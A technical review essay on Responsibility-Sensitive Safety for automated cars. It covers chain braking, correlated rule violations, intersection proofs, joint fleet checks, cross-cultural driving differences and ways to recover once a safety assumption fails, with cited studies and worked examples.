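|---|---|
| Lead car | 4.0 m/s² |
| First follower | 4.4 m/s² |
| Third follower | 5.6 m/s² |
| Fifth follower | 7.7 m/s² |
| Sixth follower | 9.4 m/s² |

The sixth follower has to brake harder than the 8 m/s² limit, although nobody did anything extreme. If that driver can't brake that hard, the car crashes and stops even more abruptly, leaving the driver behind even less room to stop.

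An automated car in the line can stop this escalation. If the sixth follower were an ego vehicle with a gap of 50.4 m and a response time of 0.3 seconds, it would need to brake at only 3.7 m/s². A radio warning that reached every driver at once would also help. If all the followers started braking 1.5 seconds after the lead car, none would have to brake harder than 4.4 m/s². The analysis would still have to assume that human drivers brake, but the warning would make their task easier.

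### Why violations come together

Estimates of how often drivers exceed a limit usually treat each limit separately. Multiplying two such estimates gives the rate at which drivers exceed both limits at once only if the two events are independent, and in traffic they often aren't.

In de Gelder and Op den Camp's recordings, cut-ins happened 4.7 times an hour. If each cut-in leaves the gap too short for 1.8 seconds, as in the earlier example of a car moving in 30 m ahead, the gap is too short for about 0.24% of driving time. On one reading of their curve, the car ahead brakes harder than 8 m/s² about once in 2,800 hours. If the events were independent, such braking would coincide with a short gap about once in 1.2 million hours.

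But drivers who cut in to reach an exit, or because something is blocking their own lane, are quite likely to brake right afterwards. If one in 100,000 cut-ins led to braking that hard, the combination would occur about once in 21,000 hours, more than 50 times as often as if cutting in and braking hard were independent.

One erratic driver can also cause others, who would otherwise drive normally, to exceed the limits the model assumes for them. A car weaving across a motorway may make one driver brake hard in front of the ego vehicle and, at the same time, make another swerve into the lane that the ego vehicle needs for its escape.

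A shared cause can make the assumptions wrong for several vehicles at once, even if nobody drives badly. Koopman and colleagues warn that a change in the environment can make a situation unsafe even though each vehicle was following the RSS rules. When a line of cars reaches an icy bridge, for example, the assumed braking rates become wrong for all of them at about the same time. A safety argument should therefore estimate how often assumptions fail together, but recordings long enough to measure how often one rare event occurs are usually far too short to measure how often two occur together.

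### When the ego vehicle changes what others do

The ego vehicle's movements affect the people around it. *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (2025) studies a car merging from a ramp, and predicts the other driver's behaviour based on whether that driver is cautious or aggressive when the ego vehicle comes close. A cautious driver may open a gap, while an aggressive one may close it.

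Worst-case reasoning avoids part of this problem, because the proof covers every movement inside the behaviour envelope, whatever its cause. But the ego vehicle can still cause other road users to leave the envelope. If it brakes hard for a plastic bag, the driver behind may swerve into the next lane more sharply than RSS assumes.

For the same reason, a developer can't rely on old data to check a new version of the software. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a simulator that reproduces real accident rates for one driving policy. The developer then changes the policy, and once in a hundred million times the car does something odd that confuses human drivers. The simulator may not model their confusion, because the old policy never caused it.

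*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* offers a way to measure such influence. It compares the collision-free accelerations that remain open to another road user after the ego vehicle's actual move with those that would have remained after the move people normally expect:

$$\text{reduction} = \frac{V_{\text{expected}} - V_{\text{actual}}}{V_{\text{expected}}}$$

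Here $V$ is the size of the set of collision-free accelerations. A score of 1 means that the ego vehicle left the other road user no collision-free accelerations, and a negative score means that it left them a larger set than expected.

The same idea helps describe the tailgater's position. If the ego vehicle brakes at 4 m/s², the follower can still avoid a crash by braking at 7.3 m/s² or more after reacting, but if the ego vehicle brakes at 8 m/s², the follower cannot brake hard enough. RSS treats these choices alike, whereas the measure would usually score them differently. However, the score depends heavily on which move counts as "expected". If people expect hard braking in the situation, the ego vehicle scores zero for doing it.

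### Proofs for intersections

At an intersection, each driver's safe choice may depend on what the other driver has already done. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* addresses this for an ego vehicle that turns right across oncoming traffic, as in Japan, and may have to stop as quickly as possible.

The researchers describe each of the two cars with three small models, for its position, speed and response time. A program combines the six models into a map of everything that can happen, such as the ego vehicle entering the shared area before or after the other car. A collision is any moment when both cars are inside that area. The program works backwards from the final outcomes, calculating at each step what must have been true beforehand to avoid a collision. The result is a condition on the cars' starting positions and speeds.

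The other driver may accelerate, cruise or brake at first. The proof covers all these behaviours by tracking the other car's fastest and slowest possible motions together, so it doesn't need to test each behaviour in between. Testing can easily miss a danger that arises from only one unusual behaviour.

The proof still assumes that both cars stay in their lanes and that, once the ego vehicle is in the shared area, the other driver brakes after the response time. In the experiments, the response time was 0.3 seconds for both cars, with braking of 5 m/s². At 14 m/s, a driver who took 1.5 seconds to respond would need about 17 m more to stop. A longer response time in the model would cover such a driver, but fewer starting positions would count as safe.

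The study's simulations produced no collisions when the condition held, but in them the other driver also braked on seeing the ego vehicle. The results therefore confirm the derivation but provide no evidence about drivers who fail to brake.

The proof also covers only two vehicles. It excludes cars waiting at the red light, because they are required to stay there, and cars behind the ego vehicle, because they are required to keep their distance. It therefore doesn't cover tailgaters, even though the manoeuvre it certifies is braking as hard as possible, which could cause a tailgater to hit the ego vehicle.

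### Joint safety checks

Several recent methods check all vehicles together, mostly for fleets whose members cooperate. *Combinatorial Safety-Critical Coordination of Multi-Agent Systems via Mixed-Integer Responsibility Allocation* (2026) starts from pairwise limits on how quickly two vehicles may approach each other. These limits do not have the one-sided structure of RSS, and in dense traffic a vehicle may be unable to satisfy all of them. The paper therefore assigns each limit to at least one vehicle, so that they don't all react to the same danger, but all the vehicles must agree on the assignment. *Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters* (2025) assigns responsibility through an auction instead.

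Another approach is to solve for everyone's movements at once. *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* (2026) notes that researchers often break a group problem into pairs and consider only the least safe pair. It instead uses one calculation for the whole group, in which each vehicle's weight reflects how far it will depart from its preferred movement to keep the group safe. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) also filters the controls of all vehicles together. *Handling Pedestrian Uncertainty in Coordinating Autonomous Vehicles at Signal-Free Intersections* (2025) coordinates connected cars but still sets their safety distances pair by pair.

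A fleet that controls every car on the road doesn't need to assume that human drivers comply. *COSAFE* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for ordinary roads, which automated cars share with human drivers. A roadside computer collects the plans of nearby automated cars and predicts everyone's movements for the next three seconds. If some of the plans would lead to a collision, a missed stop signal or a deadlock, it chooses replacement paths for those cars jointly. It can't override human drivers, so it treats their predicted paths as fixed obstacles.

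The researchers tested it in simulation on 46 routes, each with two to eight automated cars among other traffic. Across seven driving systems, safety violations fell by 87.8%. They also compared different ways of intervening for one of those systems, called TCP:

| Method of intervention | Collisions | Deadlocks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 4 |
| An earlier system that takes over cars one at a time | 10 | 6 |
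| Each unsafe car takes its own best path | 82 | 1 |
| Cars choose in a fixed order of priority | 18 | 2 |
| Joint choice | 2 | 1 |

When each car chose the path that looked best for itself, collisions rose to almost four times the original number, even though the cars shared the same information as in the joint version. This is strong evidence that separate choices can be incompatible, at least in scenarios built around conflicts between automated cars. The result does not test RSS, whose limits are designed to be compatible.

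Wang and colleagues drop the assumption that human drivers comply, since their system tries to predict when a driver is about to run a red light. They assume instead that the prediction is accurate. RSS allows for every movement inside the envelope, while their system plans around one predicted path with a safety margin. The system updates the prediction continually, but a driver who does something unexpected at close range can still cause a crash.

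When no set of paths works, the system brakes the unsafe cars at a constant rate. It does this even if a braking car would be in another vehicle's path, so a tailgater could still hit it.

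## Do the assumptions carry over between driving cultures?

The braking values in most of the examples so far, 4 m/s² for the ego vehicle and 8 m/s² for the car ahead, match a rule of thumb from German driving schools. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, the notes to the company's open-source RSS software, cites this rule for its starting values, which developers can change. Changing such numbers can account for some differences between driving cultures, but other differences affect the rules themselves.

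| Difference between places | Effect on RSS | Would a new number fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| How hard drivers brake | Changes $b_{\text{front}}$ | Yes |
| How fast drivers approach blind corners | Changes the speed assumed for hidden traffic | Yes |
| Whether drivers joining a motorway speed up or slow down | None, if the envelope includes both | Not needed |
| Who gives way in practice | Changes which driver should brake | No |
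| Whether drivers keep to lanes | Makes very small sideways gaps normal | Only with an unrealistic value |
| What a horn or flashed light means | None, because RSS ignores these signals | No |

### Yielding, signals and lanes

The widest survey of such differences, *Towards Understanding Worldwide Cross-cultural Differences in Implicit Driving Cues* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2024), reviews research, online blogs and expert opinion on more than 25 countries. Much of the evidence is weak, because the research consists mainly of questionnaires and simulator studies, and several entries on horn use rely on personal blogs. The review is more useful for identifying what might differ than for measuring how much it differs.

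Some differences hardly matter to a worst-case model. On slip roads, British drivers expect a joining car to speed up, while German drivers prefer it to slow down. An ego vehicle on the main carriageway is safe if the range of behaviour it assumes includes both.

Yielding is harder to handle. According to Dong and colleagues, drivers on main roads in China commonly slow down to let side-road traffic merge, even when they have right of way, while North American drivers seldom do. They cite no study for this. If they are right, a driver on a Chinese side road may pull out expecting the ego vehicle to make room, whereas RSS is based on the assumption that the side-road driver will wait. Changing the response time or the braking limit would not help, because the model would still have the side-road car braking instead of the ego vehicle. A developer could reverse the priority, but if only some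 main-road drivers give way, neither priority rule is reliable.

Two quick flashes of the lights can mean "thank you" or "after you" in Hungary, but in Germany they announce that a driver intends to overtake or merge. RSS ignores these signals, which prevents errors from misreading them but also loses useful warnings. When a driver without priority flashes to say "I'm coming through", they are about to break the assumption that they will stop, and a human who knew the local custom would already be slowing down.

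Weak lane discipline is probably the most serious difference. RSS measures sideways position relative to the lane and can treat several parallel lanes as one wide lane, so its formulas would still work on a road where nobody follows the markings. The sideways limits are the problem. Intel derived its values by assuming that cars 2 m wide drive exactly in the middle of lanes 3 m wide, which leaves 1 m between neighbouring cars. With these values, an ego vehicle driving straight needs about 0.7 m, so the cars can pass each other.

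Suppose a motorcyclist filters past with 0.4 m to spare. The sideways distance is unsafe, so the situation becomes dangerous as soon as the rider comes too close from behind. RSS requires the rider to brake, which someone filtering through traffic will not do. If the rider then moves in front and matches the ego vehicle's speed, the ego vehicle has to restore a safe distance. At 5 m/s (18 km/h), Intel's values require a gap of about 14 m, which the next few motorcyclists will fill.

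To make the 0.4 m gap count as safe, the developer would have to assume that motorcyclists accelerate sideways at no more than about 0.08 m/s². At that limit, a rider would need five seconds to move one metre to the side. The formula allows this value, but riders weaving through traffic exceed it, so the proof would not show that the gap is safe.

There is little research on this kind of traffic. *Assessing Roundabout Safety Perceptions under Heterogeneous Traffic* (2025), a study of how safe people feel at Indian roundabouts, notes that most earlier work on the subject comes from developed countries with orderly lanes. The researchers knew of very few studies, if any, of roundabouts where many kinds of vehicle mix without keeping to lanes. Because their study is about perception, it doesn't give developers limits on how close a motorcyclist will come or how sharply one will swerve.

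### German rules on a German and a Chinese road

Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, made one of the few direct comparisons between countries. They translated German traffic rules for roads with separate carriageways into linear temporal logic, which adds ideas such as "always", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. Each rule has the form

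$$\Box(\text{premise} \Rightarrow \text{conclusion}),$$

where the box means "always". For example, the premise of the lane-change rule is that a car is crossing a lane boundary, and the conclusion is that it has a safe distance to the car behind. Exceptions in the law go into the premise.

They formalised six rules and automatically checked them against recordings of one merge in Germany and one on a Chinese highway, both from INTERACTION, a public dataset of dense traffic.

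| Rule | Violations in Germany | Violations in China |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance to the car ahead | About 8% of the time | About 4% of the time |
| Change lanes only at a safe distance from the car behind | About one lane change in four | About one in four |
| Take turns where a lane ends (the "zipper merge") | About 1% of vehicles | More than 2% |
| Overtake at least 10 km/h faster than the other car | Less often | Much more often |

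The other two rules forbid passing on the right and speeding up while being overtaken.

The German drivers followed the car ahead too closely twice as often as the Chinese drivers. These figures depend on an assumed reaction time of one second, and Esterle and colleagues found many more violations than earlier work that ignored reaction time. The lane-change result matters more for RSS, which assumes that nobody enters the ego vehicle's lane inside the safe distance. Drivers broke a similar rule about equally often on both roads, so the assumption may carry over between the two countries, but it is unreliable in both.

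The large difference in overtaking speed is less informative. German law requires a "substantially higher" speed when overtaking, and a court set the minimum difference at 10 km/h for trucks. Esterle and colleagues applied this figure to cars because they had no better one, and then to drivers in China, where German law doesn't apply. Overtaking slowly also doesn't break any RSS assumption. They caution that the difference could come from regulations, traffic conditions, or local views of what counts as substantially faster. They also had not yet checked how many of the apparent violations were false.

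Even within one country, it can be unclear who has right of way, as in a zipper merge. German motorway traffic has right of way over joining traffic, but when a lane ends, drivers in the next lane must let vehicles from it in alternately. The regulations don't specify which rule prevails, and after a crash in such a merge the drivers often share the blame. None of the four earlier formal models that Esterle and colleagues compared, including RSS, covers the zipper merge.

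### Teaching a German car to drive in China

If the differences are mostly numerical, a developer could learn them from local recordings. Lu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to do this with very little data. Inverse reinforcement learning infers drivers' apparent goals from their recorded behaviour. Their version separates a shared "archetype" of driving from weights that represent the local culture. They learned both from German motorway recordings, kept the archetype, and recalculated the weights from 1.33% of a Chinese dataset and 2.2% of an American one. The recordings cover 44,475 km of driving in Germany, 6,541 km in China and 5,068 km in the United States.

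Part of the test compared time to collision, the time until two vehicles would collide at their current speeds, in 100 randomly chosen cases from China and the United States.

| How the researchers trained the driving model | Error against Chinese recordings | Error against American recordings |
|---|---|---|
| On German data only | 5.5 s | 5.3 s |
| On German data, then adjusted with a little local data | 1.8 s | 0.42 s |
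| On 30% of the local data, with a standard neural network | 8.0 s | 11.4 s |
| On 80% of the local data, with the same network | 2.4 s | 3.4 s |

The method reproduces local traffic well, but much of what it reproduces may be congestion. German speeds in the study were mostly between 15 and 45 m/s. When Lu and colleagues sorted the Chinese and American drivers into three styles, the middle groups averaged only 6.7 and 7.7 m/s, which is less than 30 km/h on a highway. German drivers would also behave very differently in a traffic jam than on an open motorway. The study covers only highways in three countries, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fall short where there is no local data.

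It also can't supply the limits that RSS needs. If the 1.33% refers to distance, the Chinese adjustment used about 87 km of driving. That may be enough to learn how people usually follow each other, but not how hard they brake in an emergency.

### Settings for Shanghai

China adopted the structure of RSS early. In January 2019, Intel (2019) announced that the standards body China ITS had approved a proposal to base a safety standard for automated vehicles on RSS. Mobileye lists the resulting standard, 0116-2019, which uses RSS to define the minimum safe distance, dangerous situations and the proper response.

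Researchers have since tested the model on data from the Shanghai Naturalistic Driving Study, which recorded everyday driving. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) calibrated RSS on 200 cut-ins in which the time to collision fell below three seconds. *An Exploration of Cut-In Behavior and Gap Acceptance* analysed 4,734 cut-ins from the same study, including the gaps drivers accepted and whether they signalled.

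The most relevant study on following distance is *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety* by Hassanin, Wang and colleagues (2022). They tested RSS in 6,146 car-following situations, 223 of them near crashes, and judged it overly conservative. They replaced the hardest possible acceleration during the response time with the car's most recent measured acceleration, and added a small gap for when the cars stand still. With these changes, the cars drove faster on average and left smaller gaps. RSS still made at least 80% of the near crashes less severe than they had been with human drivers. In one version of the controller, the average shortest time to collision in most near crashes rose from 1.65 to 4.08 seconds.

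Hassanin and colleagues' change alters an assumption about the ego vehicle and keeps the assumptions about other drivers. Nothing about it is specific to Shanghai, and German drivers would have the same complaint. At 50 km/h, Intel's starting values give a safe distance of 41 m, while the German custom of leaving half the speed in metres gives 25 m. If the ego vehicle is not accelerating, the change reduces the 41 m to about 26 m, before adding the standstill gap.

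Intel considered a similar change but decided against it for two reasons. The software would have to account for every unintended acceleration, such as rolling downhill, and if RSS became a regulation, the distance might apply regardless of the car's planned motion. These concerns are reasonable, but they are the same in every country.

### A society's balance of safety and usefulness

Supporters of RSS see adjustable limits as a strength. Weast distinguishes explicit traffic rules, such as speed limits, from implicit ones, such as driving cautiously, which differ between cultures. Weast says the assumptions about other road users set a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness", and developers can tune them to local expectations.

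A single set of assumptions often won't fit a whole country, because driving habits vary within it. Dong and colleagues contrast New York City, where drivers set off promptly when the light turns green and honk at those who don't, with rural Vermont, where drivers wait a moment first. This difference affects safety, because a driver who sets off at once is more likely to meet somebody running the red light late.

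Driving can also differ between roads in the same city. In *Can Automated Road Vehicles Harmonize with Traffic Flow*, Althoff and Lösch analysed recordings of a boulevard and a freeway in Los Angeles, made on consecutive mornings in 2005. They assumed that a human driver needs two seconds to react and that both cars then brake at 8 m/s². After they excluded very long gaps, 52% of following distances on the boulevard and 61% on the freeway were too short. Just after a lane change, the figures were 48% and 79%. Since driving differs this much within one city, we can't learn much about Germany and China by comparing one merge from each.

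A developer could set limits for each city or type of road, which is feasible for a taxi service that operates in only a few places. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted the cost of adding a new city to be negligible, and collecting enough data to set rare-event limits for each city would be expensive. A developer could instead apply the most cautious region's limits everywhere, but cars would then keep longer gaps than most places need.

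### Copying dangerous habits

A more fundamental objection is that people may be used to driving dangerously. Elli (2021), in *AV Safety Metrics*, describes a method meant to help regulators choose an acceptable level of risk. It uses three hours of recordings of more than 30,000 vehicles on Los Angeles freeways to choose RSS values that bring the required distance as close as possible to the gaps drivers kept, without making it shorter than the gaps in safety-critical events. Elli defines these events as those with braking of 4 m/s² or more. They made up 0.15% of cases, and the method treats the rest as safe. A driver who tailgates for a minute without having to brake hard therefore counts as safe.

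*A Driving Risk Surrogate and Its Application in Car-Following Scenario at Expressway* (2022) similarly assumes that interactions in everyday driving are generally safe, and on that basis fits a model of risk to about 20 minutes of traffic in Nanjing. These interactions are safe in the sense that almost none end in a crash, but Althoff and Lösch's figures suggest that many drivers avoid a crash only because the car ahead rarely brakes as hard as it could.

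To see how fitting can go wrong, suppose drivers in some city usually leave a one-second gap (25 m at 90 km/h), and the regulator wants RSS to require no more than that. With the values from the earlier examples, lowering $b_{\text{front}}$ from 8 to 4.8 m/s² would do this. But cars in that city have the same brakes as cars elsewhere. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s², an ego vehicle that holds its speed for 0.3 seconds and then brakes at the planned 4 m/s² will hit it at 13 m/s (47 km/h).

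The regulator could get the same 25 m honestly by leaving the assumption about the front car at 8 m/s² and requiring the ego vehicle to brake at 5.8 m/s² instead of 4 m/s². The proof would still cover a front car that brakes at 8 m/s². Passengers would have a rougher ride in an emergency, and the driver behind, who is probably also only one second back, would have less time to stop. These are real drawbacks, but a society can reasonably weigh them.

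So I would accept Weast's position for the ego vehicle's settings, but not for the assumptions about other people. How gently the car should brake is partly a matter of taste, but the assumptions about other drivers should match how hard they actually brake. If drivers in a city brake later and harder than elsewhere, RSS should require longer gaps there, even though local people may expect shorter ones.

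Local customs can still guide the car where they don't undermine safety. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts, partly about a car stuck behind a cyclist on a road where solid lines forbid crossing to the other side. The experts consistently put safety first but were flexible about the letter of the law. All but one worked in the Netherlands, the United States or Britain, so their agreement is not evidence of a worldwide norm.

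### Do legal gaps invite cut-ins?

The last, practical objection is that a legal gap may attract a stream of cut-ins, so some people argue that the car should deliberately follow too closely.

Althoff and Lösch tested this by replaying the Los Angeles recordings as if each car were automated and reacted in 0.3 seconds. The gaps between cars were unchanged, but now only 3% of them on the boulevard and 1% on the freeway were too short. Just after another car merged, the figures were 11% and 14%. Althoff and Lösch conclude that automated cars can keep a safe distance without any increased risk from cut-ins.

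This conclusion depends on assuming that the car behind brakes as hard as the car in front. Under that assumption, a gap of 7.5 m counts as safe at 90 km/h, compared with 50.4 m under RSS when the ego vehicle plans to brake at only 4 m/s². An ego vehicle with RSS settings like these would not blend in nearly as well. The replay also can't show whether longer gaps attract more cut-ins, because the gaps never changed.

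The recordings suggest that drivers prefer to merge into longer gaps. By the standard for human reactions, 52% and 61% of ordinary gaps were too short, compared with 24% and 29% of the gaps that drivers merged into. The difference is partly because a car needs room to fit. Drivers still merged into some gaps that were already too short, so following closely would not keep everyone out.

Leaving a legal gap also delays a car less than it might seem. In the earlier example, a driver moves in 30 m ahead at 90 km/h, and the ego vehicle has to drop back about 20 m, which delays it by 0.8 seconds. Even with 60 such cut-ins an hour, about 13 times the rate that de Gelder and Op den Camp recorded, the delay would total less than a minute. If each gap took 1.8 seconds to become safe again, the proof about the car ahead would not hold for 108 seconds, or 3% of the hour, whereas a car that deliberately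 followed too closely would lack that proof for the whole hour.

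## What can a car do once an assumption has failed?

After an ordinary cut-in, the ego vehicle can regain its safe distance within a few seconds by slowing down. Other failures last longer, such as when a driver crosses a solid line and stays on the wrong side, or when the road is frozen. The duty to evade in RSS may prevent a crash, but no proof guarantees that it will. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to adjust the ego vehicle's assumptions or its driving, ideally so that a proof applies again.

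| Remedy | What changes after a failure | What the remedy still assumes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping broken rules | The ego vehicle allows for more movements by the offender | There is still time to react | Less room to drive, even after false alarms |
| Small regions | The car switches to limits that suit the conditions | It has chosen the right region | Long gaps when conditions are unclear |
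| Estimating the driver | The predicted area grows or shrinks with the driver's behaviour | The next few seconds resemble the last few | A wide berth around erratic drivers |
| Risk budget | A stricter controller takes over after too many risky steps | A safe move still exists | Somewhat more failures than with constant strictness |
| Backup controller | A simpler controller takes over | The backup's own assumptions hold | The car may not reach its goal |

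### Dropping a rule for the driver who broke it

Set-based prediction computes the area that another road user could reach, normally leaving out illegal movements. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) uses eleven assumptions. Some are physical, such as a limit of 8 m/s² on how hard a vehicle accelerates or brakes. Others, from the international Convention on Road Traffic, are that drivers stay on the road, give way where they must, don't reverse, and keep out of oncoming lanes. The ego vehicle may follow a planned path only if the path never overlaps an area that another road user could occupy at the same moment.

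Koschi and Althoff, in *SPOT*, an earlier paper from 2017, first described what to do when somebody breaks an assumption. The software drops it for that road user and keeps it for everyone else. In the 2020 version, a numerical limit rises to the measured value plus a small margin, so a car that brakes at 10 m/s² gets a new limit of 10.5 m/s². The lane rule loosens in stages:

| What the driver has done | Where the prediction lets the car go |
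|---|---|
| Nothing wrong, under the strictest setting | Its present lane |
| Nothing wrong, under the default setting | Any lane in its direction of travel |
| Entered an oncoming lane | Any lane in either direction |
| Left the lanes altogether | Anywhere its acceleration limit allows |

Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 14 m/s (50 km/h) on a two-lane road with a solid centre line, and another car approaches at the same speed. By default, the area the other car could reach ends at the line. The ego vehicle's lane is free, so its software verifies a short path straight ahead, along with an emergency stop to use if it can't verify the next stretch.

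When the other car crosses the line, the software finds it in the next planning cycle in a lane that runs against its direction of travel, and drops the assumption that it will stay on its own side. The area the car could reach now covers both lanes, so the ego vehicle's path straight ahead fails the check. The ego vehicle would normally carry out the emergency stop it had already verified, but the proof for that stop relied on the same assumption and no longer holds.

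The ego vehicle is sure to stop before the other car arrives only if they are at least 50 m apart when the other car crosses the line. Braking as hard as in the red-light example, the ego vehicle needs about 16.5 m and two seconds to stop. In that time the other car could cover about 33 m if it accelerates as much as Koschi and Althoff's default limits allow. If the other car crosses 30 m away and holds its speed, and neither driver steers clear, they collide at a closing speed of 21 m/s (75 km/h).

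Even 50 m only ensures that the ego vehicle will have stopped by the time of any collision with the other car. This would satisfy "passive safety", the standard Koschi and Althoff used for tests with pedestrians in a car park, but it is much less reassuring when the other road user is a car.

The delay comes from waiting for another car to break a rule. A car drifting towards the line hasn't broken the lane rule yet, so the area it is predicted to occupy stays on its own side. Faster computers would hardly help, since the prediction took only about 10 milliseconds per cycle on average.

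Hard braking raises the same problem. If the car ahead brakes at 10 m/s² and the model raises its assumed braking limit to 10.5 m/s², the safe distance at 90 km/h grows from 50.4 m to about 60 m, just as the real gap starts to shrink. When a driver cuts in too close, Koschi and Althoff predict that car's movements in its new lane and let the ego vehicle try to restore the gap. If the ego vehicle can't avoid a collision, they hold the other driver solely responsible.

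Dropping an assumption can also leave the car much less room to drive in. Most of the assumptions refer to the road, so when another vehicle leaves it, the software can no longer apply the limits on speed, priority and following distance either. Only the acceleration limit remains. If that limit is 8 m/s², the other vehicle could be anywhere within 4 m of its expected position after one second, and within 36 m after three.

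False alarms have the same effect. In March 2019, Koschi and Althoff ran the prediction in a BMW during four drives on a 17 km route near Munich. These are some of the assumptions that the software had to loosen:

| Assumption | Share of cases in which the software loosened it |
|---|---|
| Motor vehicles accelerate or brake at no more than 8 m/s² | 0.03% |
| Motor vehicles exceed the speed limit by at most 20% | 0.21% |
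| Motor vehicles stay in permitted lanes | 2.27% |
| Pedestrians move at no more than 2 m/s | 5.83% |
| Cyclists stay in permitted lanes | 31.07% |

Most of these cases were measurement errors or gaps in the map, not bad driving. The highest acceleration recorded for a motor vehicle was about 14.6 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can deliver. The figures also don't give the share of drivers who break a rule. They cover 90,779 motor vehicles in 68 km of driving, so the researchers almost certainly counted the same vehicle again in each planning cycle.

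The planner found a safe path in all but a few situations. In one exception, nobody had done anything wrong, but the map was incomplete. It had no cycle lane where a cyclist was riding, so the software treated the cyclist as having left the road. It also lacked the rule that an oncoming car had to give way.

The BMW never followed the planned paths, because the authorities had not yet approved it to do so. The researchers calculated the paths afterwards from recordings of the drives. The drives therefore show that the method usually leaves enough room in real traffic, but not that a car can recover in time once an assumption has failed.

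### Dividing driving conditions into small regions

Traffic rules don't help when the road changes. Koopman and colleagues list events that could violate the assumptions behind the RSS following distance even if a developer knew the value of every parameter. The last column of the table is a rough judgement and isn't part of their list.

| Event | Example | Would the car have any warning? |
|---|---|---|
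| The car ahead moves backwards | It slides down an icy hill | Often, from the temperature and a map |
| The car ahead stops harder than the limit | It hits a boulder that has just fallen onto the road | No |
| The road loses grip | Sudden ice, or a truck that spills its load of slime eels | Sometimes for ice |
| The ego vehicle brakes worse than expected | Overheated brakes, or water from a puddle | Yes, if it tests its brakes |
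| Equipment fails | The brakes give out during an emergency stop | Rarely |
| Somebody makes an unusual manoeuvre | A close cut-in, or a leader that swerves to reveal a slow car | Sometimes |

Assuming the worst about grip and brakes everywhere would guard against some of these events, but it would require impractically long gaps between cars. Koopman and colleagues instead propose dividing the car's operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions it is designed to handle, into many small regions called micro-ODDs. One region might be flat, dry motorway, and another a steep road with patches of ice. A region can also include equipment faults and the kinds of events the car should expect.

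The developer sets limits on grip, slope and braking for each region, calculates the longest gap those limits could require, and proves that this gap is safe. A test track can then reproduce the region's worst case. On the road, the software estimates the current conditions and switches between regions as they change. If the conditions fit no region, the software enters a defensive region, where it would usually stop the car.

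Koopman and colleagues calculated example gaps for two cars travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds. This is a selection, converted from multiples of gravity:

| Hardest braking by the car ahead | Ego brakes at 0.5 m/s² or more | 2.9 m/s² or more | 5.9 m/s² or more | 9.8 m/s² or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2.9 m/s² | 621.0 m | 25.7 m | 2.2 m | 1.4 m |
| Up to 9.8 m/s² | 695.3 m | 100.1 m | 40.5 m | 16.7 m |
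| No limit | 727.2 m | 131.9 m | 72.4 m | 48.6 m |

The gaps run from 1.4 m to 727.2 m, so a single worst case would require a gap of more than 700 m on a dry summer road. Most of this range comes from the ego vehicle's braking. Removing every limit on the car ahead adds at most about 106 m to any gap in the table, while putting the ego vehicle on ice adds more than 600 m. The method is therefore most useful for conditions that the ego vehicle can measure, such as grip and the state of its brakes, and less useful when another driver behaves unpredictably.

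The proof for a region is valid only if the car is in that region. Suppose the software selects the dry-road region and a gap of 40.5 m, but the ego vehicle is on ice and can brake at only 0.5 m/s². If the car ahead brakes at 9.8 m/s² on a cleared strip, the ego vehicle hits it at about 24 m/s (86 km/h), barely below its initial speed. Koopman and colleagues give a similar example, in which the car ahead brakes in cleared tyre tracks while the ego vehicle, slightly to one side, is on ice.

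They acknowledge that the method might look like "just shuffling uncertainty around", but answer that it separates what a developer can prove from what the car can only estimate. This is an advantage, because engineers can measure how often the software picks the wrong region and work on reducing those errors. But the errors still limit the value of the proof. If the software picks the right region 99.99% of the time, the car drives without a valid proof for one hour in every 10,000, and those hours will probably include many of the most dangerous ones.

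Koopman and colleagues suggest choosing a region by combining observations with prior expectations, as in Bayesian statistics. On a street lined with parked cars, for example, the software would rate the risk of a child running out as low in the middle of the night and medium if there are children nearby. If a ball rolled into the road, the risk would become high and the car would slow to a crawl. In near-freezing temperatures, the car would slow down before a bridge even if it hadn't detected ice. In both examples the car reacts before an assumption fails, unlike set-based prediction that waits for a violation.

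Koopman and colleagues left the mathematics of switching to future work. *VLM-CASE* suggests that a vision-language model, an AI model that interprets images and text, could supply the knowledge needed for switching. It argues that existing safety models have no source for this knowledge while the car is driving. If a vision-language model supplied it, the proof would also depend on whether that model had interpreted the scene correctly.

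### Estimating how a particular driver behaves

Drivers often show signs of trouble before they violate an assumption. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) presents a planner that uses these signs to update its estimate, as it observes another driver, of the range of control actions the driver might use, such as steering and accelerating. The planner then computes the area the other car could reach with those actions and keeps the ego vehicle out of it.

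The researchers tested this with physical vehicles in two scenarios. In one, a human-driven vehicle cut abruptly into the ego vehicle's path, which they compare to impaired driving. In the other, it moved across steadily. The estimated range grew rapidly for the erratic driver and stayed small for the steady one, and the ego vehicle kept moving safely both times. The idea can therefore work outside a simulator, but two scenarios are too few to estimate how often it fails.

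*Event-Driven Safe and Resilient Control of Automated and Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) uses a similar approach for handling a human driver in the fast lane while another car changes lanes. The software compares its model of the driver with live measurements and corrects the model's position, heading and speed. If the ego vehicle can't satisfy every requirement, it may give up some accuracy in lane-keeping or speed, but it must still satisfy the safety constraints.

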